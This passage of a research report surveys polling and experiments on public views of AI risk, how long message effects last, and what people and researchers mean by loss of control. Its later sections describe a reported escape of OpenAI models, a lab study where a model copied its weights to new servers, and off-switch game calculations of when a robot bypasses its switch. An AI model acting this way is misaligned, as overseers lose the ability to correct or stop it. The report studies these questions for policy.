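The researchers then used principal component analysis to reduce the 15 answers to a few scores, each combining answers that tend to go together. For example, if people who expect AI to damage the economy also tend to expect it to damage their own prospects, one score can represent both answers. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers.

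Next, they looked for clusters using a Gaussian mixture model. The model treats the population as a set of overlapping, roughly bell-shaped clouds and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each cloud. Adding clouds generally improves the fit, so the researchers chose the number with a formula that penalizes complexity:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L measures how well the model fits, k is the number of values it has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. Lower scores are better. The researchers settled on 20 clouds and assigned each person to the most probable one.

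From the 20 segments they picked five that combined concern about AI, or a belief that it threatened their jobs, with a habit of civic action. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presented the five in July 2025, and the later paper recommends two of them:

- **Tech-Positive Urbanites**, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are highly educated and join protests more often than average. They use AI eagerly and are more willing than most to let it manage their finances or mentor their children. Most have mid-level white-collar jobs, and they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
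- **World Guardians**, an estimated 31.2 million, are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions. They worry about the wider world more than their own jobs, for example about AI making decisions in war (57%) and politics (54%). Sixty percent say there isn't enough regulation of AI.

The paper says both segments are "particularly receptive" to messages about everyday harms, but nobody tested the messages on them. The message test used a separate American sample four months later. These messages also fit the World Guardians poorly, since they feel their own jobs are fairly safe and already link AI to war and other dangers to society. A message about human control of weapons might suit them better than one about jobs, but that would need to be tested.

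The segments also don't show who is easiest to mobilize. The researchers chose them partly because their members already take civic action, so their high activity isn't surprising. A campaign gains more from a less active person who might sign a petition about AI only after seeing the right message than from someone who signs most petitions and might have signed anyway. To find people who act because of a message, researchers would have to randomly assign messages within each segment and compare the effects.

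The segments may not be natural groups, either. A mixture model can split a continuous range of opinion into separate groups, and assigning each person to a single group hides doubtful cases. Someone with a 40% chance of being a World Guardian and a 35% chance of belonging to another group counts entirely as a World Guardian. Different choices of method also produce different groups. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, divides the public into six "mindsets".

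### Differences between countries

People in English-speaking countries tend to be more negative about AI than people in continental Europe. In the Mandate survey that Social Europe describes, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in the seven continental countries. Many continental Europeans were neutral or didn't know, including 45% in Italy, 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports the same divide in a different set of nine countries.

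The polls can't show whether a message has a larger effect on audiences where fewer people have made up their minds, or a smaller effect because the undecided have seen little reason to care.

When British adults chose their own topics, they raised catastrophe almost as often as jobs. Between April 15 and 30, 2026, an AI interviewer run by YouGov asked more than 1,200 of them what they would tell the leaders of AI companies. About 31% raised jobs, 27% regulation and corporate power, and 26% safety and catastrophic risk, a category that includes both loss of human control and military uses. The participants volunteered for the interview and were not representative of the country. Still, the result suggests that at least some Britons think about catastrophe, even though the extinction message did worst in the British trial of March 2026.

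A country can seem optimistic about AI in one survey and worried in another, as Italy does. In October 2023, a poll published by the UK government (2023) found that Italians were more likely to say AI's benefits outweighed its risks, while people in Britain, France and Germany were more likely to say the opposite. In Pew's 25-country survey of early 2025, Italy was among the four most concerned countries, with the United States, Australia and Brazil, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. Italian opinion may have changed in between, but the questions also differed, and Pew interviewed Italians by telephone while the earlier poll was online.

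There is less evidence from outside Europe and North America, and it is mixed. Ipsos' *AI in the Future* (2026) compares five countries and finds people in India and the Philippines confident that AI will speed up development. Brazilians accept the technology but worry about jobs and control, much as Americans do, and the French are the most cautious. India was also among the three countries most worried about losing human skills or creativity, so confidence and concern can coexist. Views differed within Asia in the 2023 poll, with people in Singapore and South Korea leaning toward seeing benefits and people in Japan toward seeing risks.

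Comparisons with poorer countries need extra care. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on face-to-face interviews in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and several other countries, and people may answer an interviewer differently from a web form. Many respondents also knew little about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about it, but far fewer had in some poorer countries. A warning about losing control of AI might be the first thing some people there had heard about it, so American experiments are a poor guide to how they would react.

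## How long the effects last

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of showing people a message. Campaigners need effects that last until an election or a vote in Congress, which may be months away.

Hoes and Gilardi took their last measurement in the same session in which they showed participants the headlines, and Hou and colleagues did the same with their longer texts. Kestin and Soares ran their second survey right after the Harvard talk. The groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) turned their dials while they listened to the script. Trippenbach and colleagues report no follow-up to their message test. Menon and Zhang, who tested forecasts of automation, relied on a single survey. According to ScienceBlog, they suggest that future researchers question the same people several times.

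The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, showed articles and videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch people in December 2022. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The group didn't check how long the rise lasted, and its April 2023 follow-up with 350 new participants also measured only short-term effects.

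No published experiment appears to have given people a warning about extinction, lost jobs or loss of control and then questioned them again days or weeks later. The closest is a field experiment that surveyed more than 1,500 American workers three times, but it was about automated decision-making. For now, research on other political subjects is the best guide to how long the effects of AI messages last.

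### What remains after ten days or a month

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, analyzed 18 experiments in which participants saw a message, answered questions, and answered the same questions about ten days later without seeing the message again. On average, the later effect was 44% as large as the first.

Coppock expected the effects of new information to last longer than those of a frame. In his model, people answer a question by weighing several considerations. Someone judging an AI law, for example, might consider safety and cost. A message that emphasizes safety may lead them to give safety more weight, but that weight can drift back once they think about something else. A report that an AI system escaped from a test gives them a new fact, which they may remember.

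The results fit this theory. On average, 18% of the effect remained in the experiments whose effects Coppock expected to fade most, 34% in the middle group, and 58% in those that mainly provided information. Wording a gun-control question in terms of either public safety or individual rights had a strong effect at first, but none of it remained after ten days. Evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of its effect.

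These rates are rough. Coppock registered his predictions in advance for only ten of the 18 experiments, and those ten included none of the five whose effects he expected to last longest. The effect of the same material could also last longer in one sample than in another. Statements by conservative senators kept 21% of their effect in a nationally representative sample, but 60% among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

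The size of a message's initial effect didn't predict what share of that effect remained. The message with the largest effect on the day of a test may therefore not have the largest effect a month later.

One of the 18 experiments had a longer follow-up. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) assigned 3,571 Mechanical Turk workers to read one of five published opinion pieces or nothing. They measured opinions immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The immediate effects averaged 0.52 standard deviations, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. About 52% of the immediate effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30.

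The effect fell quickly and then leveled off. If it had kept halving every ten days, only 12.5% would have remained after 30 days. Dropout was fairly low, with 84% of participants returning for the second survey and 69% for the third, and the researchers found no sign that the articles affected who came back. To check whether people were just repeating answers they remembered, they also had about half of those who returned for the second survey read another article first, but this made little difference.

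All five articles argued for libertarian positions. The libertarian Cato Institute, which employed two of the researchers, paid the participants. Each article made a full argument and took two to four minutes to read, so the effects of a few headlines about AI might fade faster.

Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that effects continue to shrink after the first month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to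 distinguish from zero.

### An illustration with a 0.25-point effect

The table applies these rates to a hypothetical message that raises belief in an AI catastrophe by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The example is an illustration, since none of the rates come from messages about AI risk.

| Source of the rate | Time since the message | Share remaining | Effect remaining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
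| Coppock, experiments he expected to fade most | 10 days | 18% | 0.05 |
| Coppock, average of 18 experiments | 10 days | 44% | 0.11 |
| Coppock, experiments that mainly gave information | 10 days | 58% | 0.15 |
| Coppock and colleagues, opinion pieces | 30 days | 50% | 0.13 |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% | 0.09–0.11 |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chatbots | 5–10 months | 14% | 0.04 |

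The appropriate rate may depend on the reader. A headline saying that AI could escape human control is new information to someone who has never heard the idea, but only a reminder to someone who has heard it many times. If Coppock's theory is right, the effect should last longer for the reader who learned something new.

Detecting the small effects that remain at follow-up requires large samples. If answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 points. To detect an effect of 0.11 points, they need about 1,300 per group at the follow-up, which means starting with about 1,900 per group if 69% return.

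A follow-up that is too small can make an effect seem to have vanished. Coppock describes an earlier experiment in which a frame raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later, when only about half of the participants returned, the effect was 0.41 points, which was not significantly different from either zero or 0.71.

### Rival messages, repetition and prior opinions

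Outside an experiment, people who hear a warning about AI will probably hear someone disagree with it later. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people hear both sides of an argument at different times. One of their topics was the Patriot Act, which expanded U.S. government surveillance after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

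When the competing messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who formed a considered opinion as they took in the first message tended to stick to that opinion and gave the later message less weight. The effect of the earlier message doesn't necessarily fade completely. When Coppock repeated the Patriot Act experiment, 61% of the effect remained after ten days.

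A warning should matter more to most audiences if it is the last thing they hear before they decide. This is one reason to repeat a message, but in a framing experiment with 1,324 participants, seeing the same frame repeatedly did not systematically strengthen its effect on opinion.

Prolonged persuasion can also achieve little. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a pilot with 4,423 people, in which a chatbot either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account whenever the subject came up. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations while it was running. Nine weeks after it ended, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. Persuasion also had little effect in the main experiment, which was on universal basic income.

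People with firm opinions are usually harder to persuade in the first place. When Coppock and colleagues gave four of their articles to 2,181 journalists, legislative staff and other policy professionals, the effects averaged 0.28 standard deviations, about half the average in the Mechanical Turk sample. The professionals had probably heard many of the arguments before, but they also differed from the Mechanical Turk sample in age, education and other ways. According to UC Merced, Menon and Zhang offer a similar explanation for the weak effect of their forecasts, describing Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn".

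### China and the promised benefits

Warnings about AI compete with two common arguments for moving quickly: that AI will bring large benefits, such as new medicines, and that slowing down would let China win.

The argument about medicine has a receptive audience. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of February and March 2026, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, and 16% expected a negative one. Annenberg's two surveys covered 13 areas, and medical research was the only one in which optimists outnumbered pessimists.

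Only 5% expected a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China", while 43% expected a negative one and 30% weren't sure. Someone who fears that AI will help China overtake the United States would give a negative answer, and might want American companies to speed up for that reason. So these answers don't show that the argument about China fails.

In a YouGov poll from May 29 to June 1, 2026, Americans also agreed more with hopeful statements about AI than with the starkest warning. The poll didn't tell them who had made each statement. Sixty-five percent agreed with Google's Sundar Pichai that AI will make possible things nobody can picture today. Twenty-two percent agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50% disagreed. But a person could accept both statements, because Pichai's doesn't deny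 that AI is dangerous.

Milder warnings do better against optimism about AI. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Rethink Priorities estimated that more than two-thirds of U.S. adults would favor its statements about risk over one in favor of accelerating AI. People who agreed with one risk statement also tended to agree with the others. A statement about ethical problems was more popular when it didn't contrast them with "speculative" risks, so campaigners may lose support by dismissing one another's concerns.

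These surveys compare the popularity of arguments, not their effects on people who hear both. The experiment with a politician's speeches about jobs comes closer to measuring those effects. The balanced speech, which also promised to promote AI, still raised support for political intervention, but by less than the pessimistic one did, so including the benefits seems to have weakened the warning. But participants read both sides at once, and Chong and Druckman's work suggests that the result could differ if they read the hopeful message a week later.

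There is less evidence on how the argument about China affects people who have heard a warning. The polls that mentioned China gave the argument to every respondent, so they can't show how much it reduced support. Researchers could give everyone the same warning, then have a randomly chosen half read the argument about China a week later.

### What changed in four months

The Annenberg panel shows how opinion moved when researchers gave people no message. Its 1,241 members answered questions in February or March 2026 and again in June or July.

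Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, with increases among both Democrats (57% to 69%) and Republicans (39% to 54%). The share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose slightly. Both of these changes could be due to chance.

Annenberg calculated these changes in two ways. Comparing the full samples gives a rise in opposition to data centers of 11.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Comparing each panel member's two answers gives 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The second interval is narrower because the method removes lasting differences between people. This method also shows that the rise didn't come from a change in who took part. It puts the change in pessimism about AI's overall effect between −5.1 and +2.3 points, which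 rules out a large increase.

Opposition to data centers may have little to do with fear of AI. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people who opposed an AI data center in their community about three reasons. Electricity costs were a reason for 72%, water use for 64% and noise for 41%. The list didn't include any danger from AI itself, so some opponents may also have been worried about that.

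For the question about AI's overall effect on the country, Annenberg also reports a test-retest correlation of 0.64 between people's spring and summer answers. People who were one standard deviation more pessimistic than average in the spring were, on average, 0.64 standard deviations more pessimistic than average in the summer. The spring answers account for about 41% of the variation in the summer answers (0.64²).

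The remaining variation includes both real changes of mind and noise. Someone who hesitates between "somewhat negative" and a neutral answer may choose differently each time without having changed their opinion. Suppose, hypothetically, that noise would limit the correlation to 0.80 even if nobody's opinion changed. The correlation between people's underlying opinions would then be 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. Two surveys four months apart can't show how much noise there was.

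The correlation also doesn't measure changes in the average. If everyone became more negative by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation for data centers was 0.55, not much lower than for AI's overall effect, although the average for data centers changed far more.

### Trends from 2023 to late 2026

Pew's question about whether Americans are more concerned or excited about AI is one of the few that pollsters have repeated for long enough to measure a trend over several years. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was 50% in June 2025.

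Quinnipiac's repeated questions begin later, but show another rise:

| What people said | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% | 30% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

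In September 2026, after the OpenAI model's escape and during a month of public warnings, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. Neither the incident nor the warnings visibly changed this answer, though people can fear a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

There is too little evidence to show a trend in opinion about the pace of AI. The share of YouGov respondents who said "too fast" fell from 71% in early May 2026 to 65% in the poll that began on May 29, but the questions were not identical, so the drop may not reflect any change in opinion. Pew Research Center's figure comes from a single survey.

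Polls on extinction are even easier to misread. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race, and in September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. The 27-point difference may not reflect a rise in concern, because threatening survival is a weaker claim than ending the human race and the pollsters used different methods.

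The Existential Risk Observatory asked two samples of participants, in December 2022 and April 2023, to name possible causes of human extinction before showing them any message. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. News about ChatGPT may explain the increase, but so may the difference between the samples, since the first included Dutch participants and the second was entirely American.

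The larger changes in these polls are at least as big as many effects in experiments. If opinions follow a bell curve, the rise in opposition to data centers equals a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. That is close to the immediate effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on belief that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe, if answers on their five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1. But campaigners can rarely get the whole public to read five headlines, and part of the headlines' effect would probably fade within days.

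A series of polls can't show that events persuade people better than messages do. Most people learn about events from news reports, which frame them in one way or another. People's own experience with AI also changed. The share of Americans who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac. The polls have no control group that missed the news or never used AI, so they can't separate the effects of events, framing and personal experience. They can also miss a rise in worry that fades before the next poll.

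Annenberg finished its summer survey on July 19, 2026, two days before OpenAI disclosed the escape. If it interviewed the same people again, it could measure how their views changed after the incident, though the September warnings and other news since July would also have affected their answers.

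## Whether the public and researchers mean the same thing by control

Suppose a new poll found that more Americans worried about losing control of AI after the OpenAI model's escape in July 2026. Some of them might be picturing a machine nobody can switch off, and others a company nobody can hold to account. Both groups would give the same answer, but a law that addressed one group's worry might not address the other's.

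### What researchers mean by loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks published in February, gives one of the most widely agreed definitions of loss of control. It happens when one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of tasks, come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

The escape of OpenAI's models probably falls short of this, since its limited consequences suggest that regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

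According to the report, losing control of AI would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot that can't reach other computers has little opportunity to undermine control, even if it has the ability and the tendency.

The report focuses on active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight, for example by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people gradually hand over important decisions to AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes the passive form to pressures such as competition and to strong trust in AI's decisions.

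Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide which patients to treat first. Staff check its choices at the start, then stop because it is usually right. Ten years later, nobody there knows how to do the job without it. The system has never disobeyed anyone, and the hospital could switch it off at any time, but doing so would put patients at risk.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) describes loss of control as happening "gradually, and then suddenly," Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, whereas films usually show a sudden revolt.

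Researchers don't agree on a single definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that existing definitions differ on how capable the AI must be and on whether people can regain control. The definition in a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes systems that operate beyond their designers' intended scope, so the escaped OpenAI models would probably qualify. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

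Some specialists, like voters, use the term loosely. One AI policy practitioner, interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the paper counts a chatbot that gets around one of its safeguards as technically a loss-of-control event.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, commanding a machine is only one way for people to get what they care about, such as a dependable food supply. A town could lose control of its water supply because an AI system broke down, without the AI gaining control of anything.

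Chin and colleagues also point out that control depends on who has it and at what level. If a shop uses AI to schedule shifts, the manager may gain control over staffing while the employees lose control over their evenings. This definition covers many of the public's everyday worries, but most technical work on AI safety uses a narrower one.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues set out conditions for corrigibility in 2015, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases them. The system must shut down when asked and have no incentive to prevent its shutdown. It must also have no incentive to cause its shutdown, because a system that preferred to be off might do something alarming to make people press the button. Any new systems it creates must obey shutdown commands, and when nobody asks it to stop,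 it must do its job normally.

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the original account also requires a system not to deceive people, to repair broken safety measures, and to ensure that its programmers can still correct it as it changes. A narrower version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley requires only that the system shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the button press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing shutdown, since people might want a system to encourage them to stop it if it were about to cause a catastrophe.

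A system can have a working off switch without being corrigible. Unlike a toaster, an AI agent with access to email and servers might disable its switch, persuade the operator not to use it, or copy itself to another computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a laboratory study in which a model copied files to new servers after being told they were its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

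Corrigibility matters most, and is hardest to achieve, when a system is much more capable than the people overseeing it. Such a system would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers how that could happen:

- The system could value accepting constraints, but giving AI the right values is the problem researchers started with.
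- Its design could make escape impossible however intelligent it became, but nobody has demonstrated such a design.
- It could be too weak to escape, but then it wouldn't be the kind of system people are worried about.
- It might conclude through its own reasoning that keeping human trust is worthwhile, though this may be another version of having the right values.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, says the existing literature doesn't specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one. Hudson reports that the method worked in simple grid-based simulations and in language models that received it through their prompts. These results are encouraging, but a highly capable system with access to real servers would be a much harder test.

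### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when a system would let a person switch it off. A robot can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot aims to do what is valuable for the person but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Stopping the plan is worth 0, so an informed person would allow it in the first case and stop it in the second.

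| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by waiting, because it learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out good or bad.

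This depends on the robot being unsure. If it is certain that the plan is worth 10, letting a person with perfect judgment decide is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. If the person mistakenly stops one good plan in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch. It would make the same choice even if it were wrong and the plan were really worth −20.

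It also depends on the person judging well. Suppose the person makes the right decision with probability *q*, whether the plan is good or bad. In the original example, the value of waiting becomes:

0.6 × 10 × *q* − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 8

If the person is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 4.6 and is still the robot's best choice. If the person is right half the time, waiting is worth −1, so the robot switches itself off, which is safe but would make the robot impossible to sell.

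A robot that is more confident in its plan is more dangerous. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance to the plan being worth +10 and a 10% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is now worth 7, and waiting is worth 11*q* − 2, where *q* is the probability that the person is right. If the person is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, so the robot bypasses the switch. It would wait only if the person were right more than about 82% of the time.

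Overriding a person is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The worry is that a very capable system could treat adults the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much doubt would defer to people but be too inefficient to be useful, so making the system extremely unsure isn't a good solution either.

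Finally, the game assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person. A robot whose only goal was to finish its task would gain nothing from the person's opinion, and being stopped would keep it from finishing. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, has pointed out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A law could require an off switch in every data center without changing any of these incentives.

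### Six public meanings of control

The public rarely talks about incentives or corrigibility when discussing control of AI. Studies of public opinion suggest that people understand the word in at least six other ways, some of them close to the technical meanings.

The most personal meaning of control is choice over AI in one's own life. The Foundation for American Innovation essay begins with Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now affects how their engines deploy power at critical moments. They still drive the car but feel less in control of it, which is a different concern from a car that won't stop. According to Rutgers, 31% of employed Americans say their job requires them to use AI, so they can't simply opt out.

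Workers may also mean control over their work and what they earn from it. The essay describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI is shifting power from workers to companies and employers. Yet in an August 2025 survey, 57% of American workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. People can therefore be hopeful about the technology and still worry about who will benefit.

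Business leaders use "control" in yet another sense. Among business owners and senior executives, 86% agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority, and 56% were concerned that competitors would benefit from models trained on their company's information. Employees may fear their employer having this kind of control over its AI system.

The essay concludes that all these people worry about "who is in control". This is an interpretation, since the essay doesn't report asking anyone what the word means. But it raises a problem with polls that make voters choose between economic disruption and AI escaping human control, because the two options overlap if a worker sees losing a career to AI as a loss of control.

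Control can also mean that a human makes high-stakes decisions, and the best evidence about this meaning comes from a Rutgers survey. It used a non-random online sample of 5,154 U.S. adults, surveyed between July 5 and August 1, 2026, and covered hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said it shouldn't be used at all. Some would accept AI as an assistant, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. These answers fit concern about passive loss of control, although the questions were about particular decisions, not society's dependence on AI.

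Control can also mean public authority over the companies that build AI. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom before ChatGPT existed and found that 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When asked why, about three in ten said that nobody sought or wanted their views ("Who is going to ask me?"), and a similar share said they lacked the technical expertise. Others blamed companies or politicians, or thought technology would advance whatever anyone did.

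In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, likely U.S. voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But when members of the U.S. public described their fears about AI in their own words for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), one theme was irresponsible use, including surveillance and exploitation by corporations and governments. Some people may therefore want public authority over companies without fully trusting the government to exercise it.

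A working off switch is the meaning closest to corrigibility, and large majorities support one. The last meaning is machines taking over. Cave and colleagues asked people about the statement "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Of those asked, 44% had heard this idea, 45% were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely to come true, compared with 16% who thought it unlikely. But "more powerful" is vague, and someone could agree while thinking of faster calculations. Extinction is a clearer claim, and 27% of voters told Jain's pollsters in 2026 that AI was likely to cause it, but extinction could also result from people misusing AI.

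One person can hold several of these views at once. When asked to describe AI to a friend, a participant in the British survey combined the most personal meaning with the most dramatic one, admitting to a feeling that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over".

### Where the meanings overlap

The table compares each public meaning with the technical ones. The policies are examples, and some people would support several of them.

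| What people may mean | Closest technical idea | How one can exist without the other | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice over AI in one's own life | Little overlap | You can turn off every AI feature on your phone while a company loses control of its model | Consent, disclosure and the right to opt out |
| A worker's control over work | Passive loss of control, in part | Software can obey managers perfectly and leave staff with no say | Consultation with workers, limits on automated management |
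| A human making high-stakes decisions | Passive loss of control | A judge can sign every ruling but always follow the AI's advice | Human review |
| Public authority over companies | No direct equivalent, though regulators can require safety work | A government can control a company whose system resists shutdown | Licensing, audits and liability |
| A working off switch | Corrigibility | A switch can stop one computer while a copy of the system runs on another | Tested shutdown procedures |
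| Machines taking over | Active loss of control | A system can escape its limits without trying to rule anyone | No smarter-than-human systems until companies can control them |

Some of these goals can conflict. A perfectly corrigible system accepts correction from whoever is in charge of it. If that is a company people distrust, or a government that wants to spy on them, making the system more obedient could give that company or government more of the power people fear. Campaigners who promise to keep AI "under human control" do not specify which humans would control it.

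Human review can satisfy the public without solving the technical problem. Most of the people Rutgers surveyed would probably welcome a law requiring a person to approve every loan, parole decision and job offer, but that law would have done nothing to prevent the OpenAI models' escape.

### What do voters mean at the door?

A volunteer who canvassed for politicians who support AI safety, such as Alex Bores, wrote in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that voters had become surprisingly willing to discuss existential risk, apparently within the previous six months. The volunteer found that people would accept phrases such as "we could lose control over it".

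A critic replied that these voters were agreeing to something more ordinary than a machine takeover, which most people would think of only when discussing a film. The critic argued that most people who dislike AI object to how companies, governments and employers use it, and that they understand losing control of AI to mean that individuals have no control over these institutions. But another participant in the debate said that, in conversations with ordinary people, the main questions were whether AI would take their jobs and whether it would become Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, although people took the question about jobs more seriously.

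All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody in the exchange offered recordings or a random sample, and voters may agree with a canvasser out of politeness. The volunteer reported that other canvassers motivated by AI safety had similar conversations, but they were probably listening for the same thing. The phrases they used also don't show what voters had in mind. A voter can agree that the companies are moving too fast while thinking of a robot revolt, a layoff or a billionaire.

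The volunteer answered that voters and campaigners don't need to share a theory of extinction to work together. That may be true as long as they want the same law. The volunteer also acknowledged that a complete halt to AI development might cause a recession, which would divide people worried about jobs from people worried about extinction.

Canvassers could easily collect better evidence. Before describing any danger, they could ask, "When people talk about losing control of AI, what do you think that means?" and write down the answer word for word.

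### The statements in Hou and colleagues' experiment

Published experiments can also mix several meanings. Hou and colleagues measured belief in loss of control with three statements before people read a text and three others afterwards:

| Asked | Statement, shortened | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Before | AI can influence people's opinions and decisions | Persuasion |
| Before | People may rely too much on AI for important decisions | Passive loss of control |
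| Before | More advanced AI may be harder to override | Lack of corrigibility |
| After | AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands | Lack of understanding |
| After | Future AI may cause harms that humans can't control | Loss of control in general |
| After | Humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI | Lack of a working off switch |

The first statement is a poor measure of lost control, because television advertisements also influence people's opinions and viewers can still turn off the television. The fourth describes a reason control might fail, but people can control many things they don't fully understand, such as a car engine.

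Hou and colleagues then averaged the answers, which can hide differences between people. Suppose strong disagreement scores 1 and strong agreement scores 5. One person scores the three earlier statements 5, 5 and 2, and another scores each of them 4. Both average 4, but only the second agrees that AI may become harder to override.

The instructions also defined "AI system" as the behavior of the system alone, not the decisions of its developers or operators. This brings the questions closer to what researchers mean by control, but it also means the experiment can't measure whether people think the public has lost control of AI companies.

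The researchers have published participants' anonymized answers, so others could analyze each statement separately. A future experiment could measure whether a warning changes people's belief about turning off advanced AI by asking them to respond to that statement before and after they read the warning.

### What 86% support for an off switch means

The AI Policy Institute found 86% agreement that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. This is good evidence that few likely voters object to the idea, and it gives a politician a reasonable basis for saying that voters want people to be able to stop these systems.

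The 86% of voters who want an off switch for AI don't necessarily think it will resist being switched off. They might want the switch for the same reason they want an emergency stop on an escalator, in case a machine breaks or a child gets hurt. Voters also may not know why shutting down an AI system could be difficult. When Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average.

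The institute acknowledges that its question named no mechanism. It describes three layers of control that researchers discuss:

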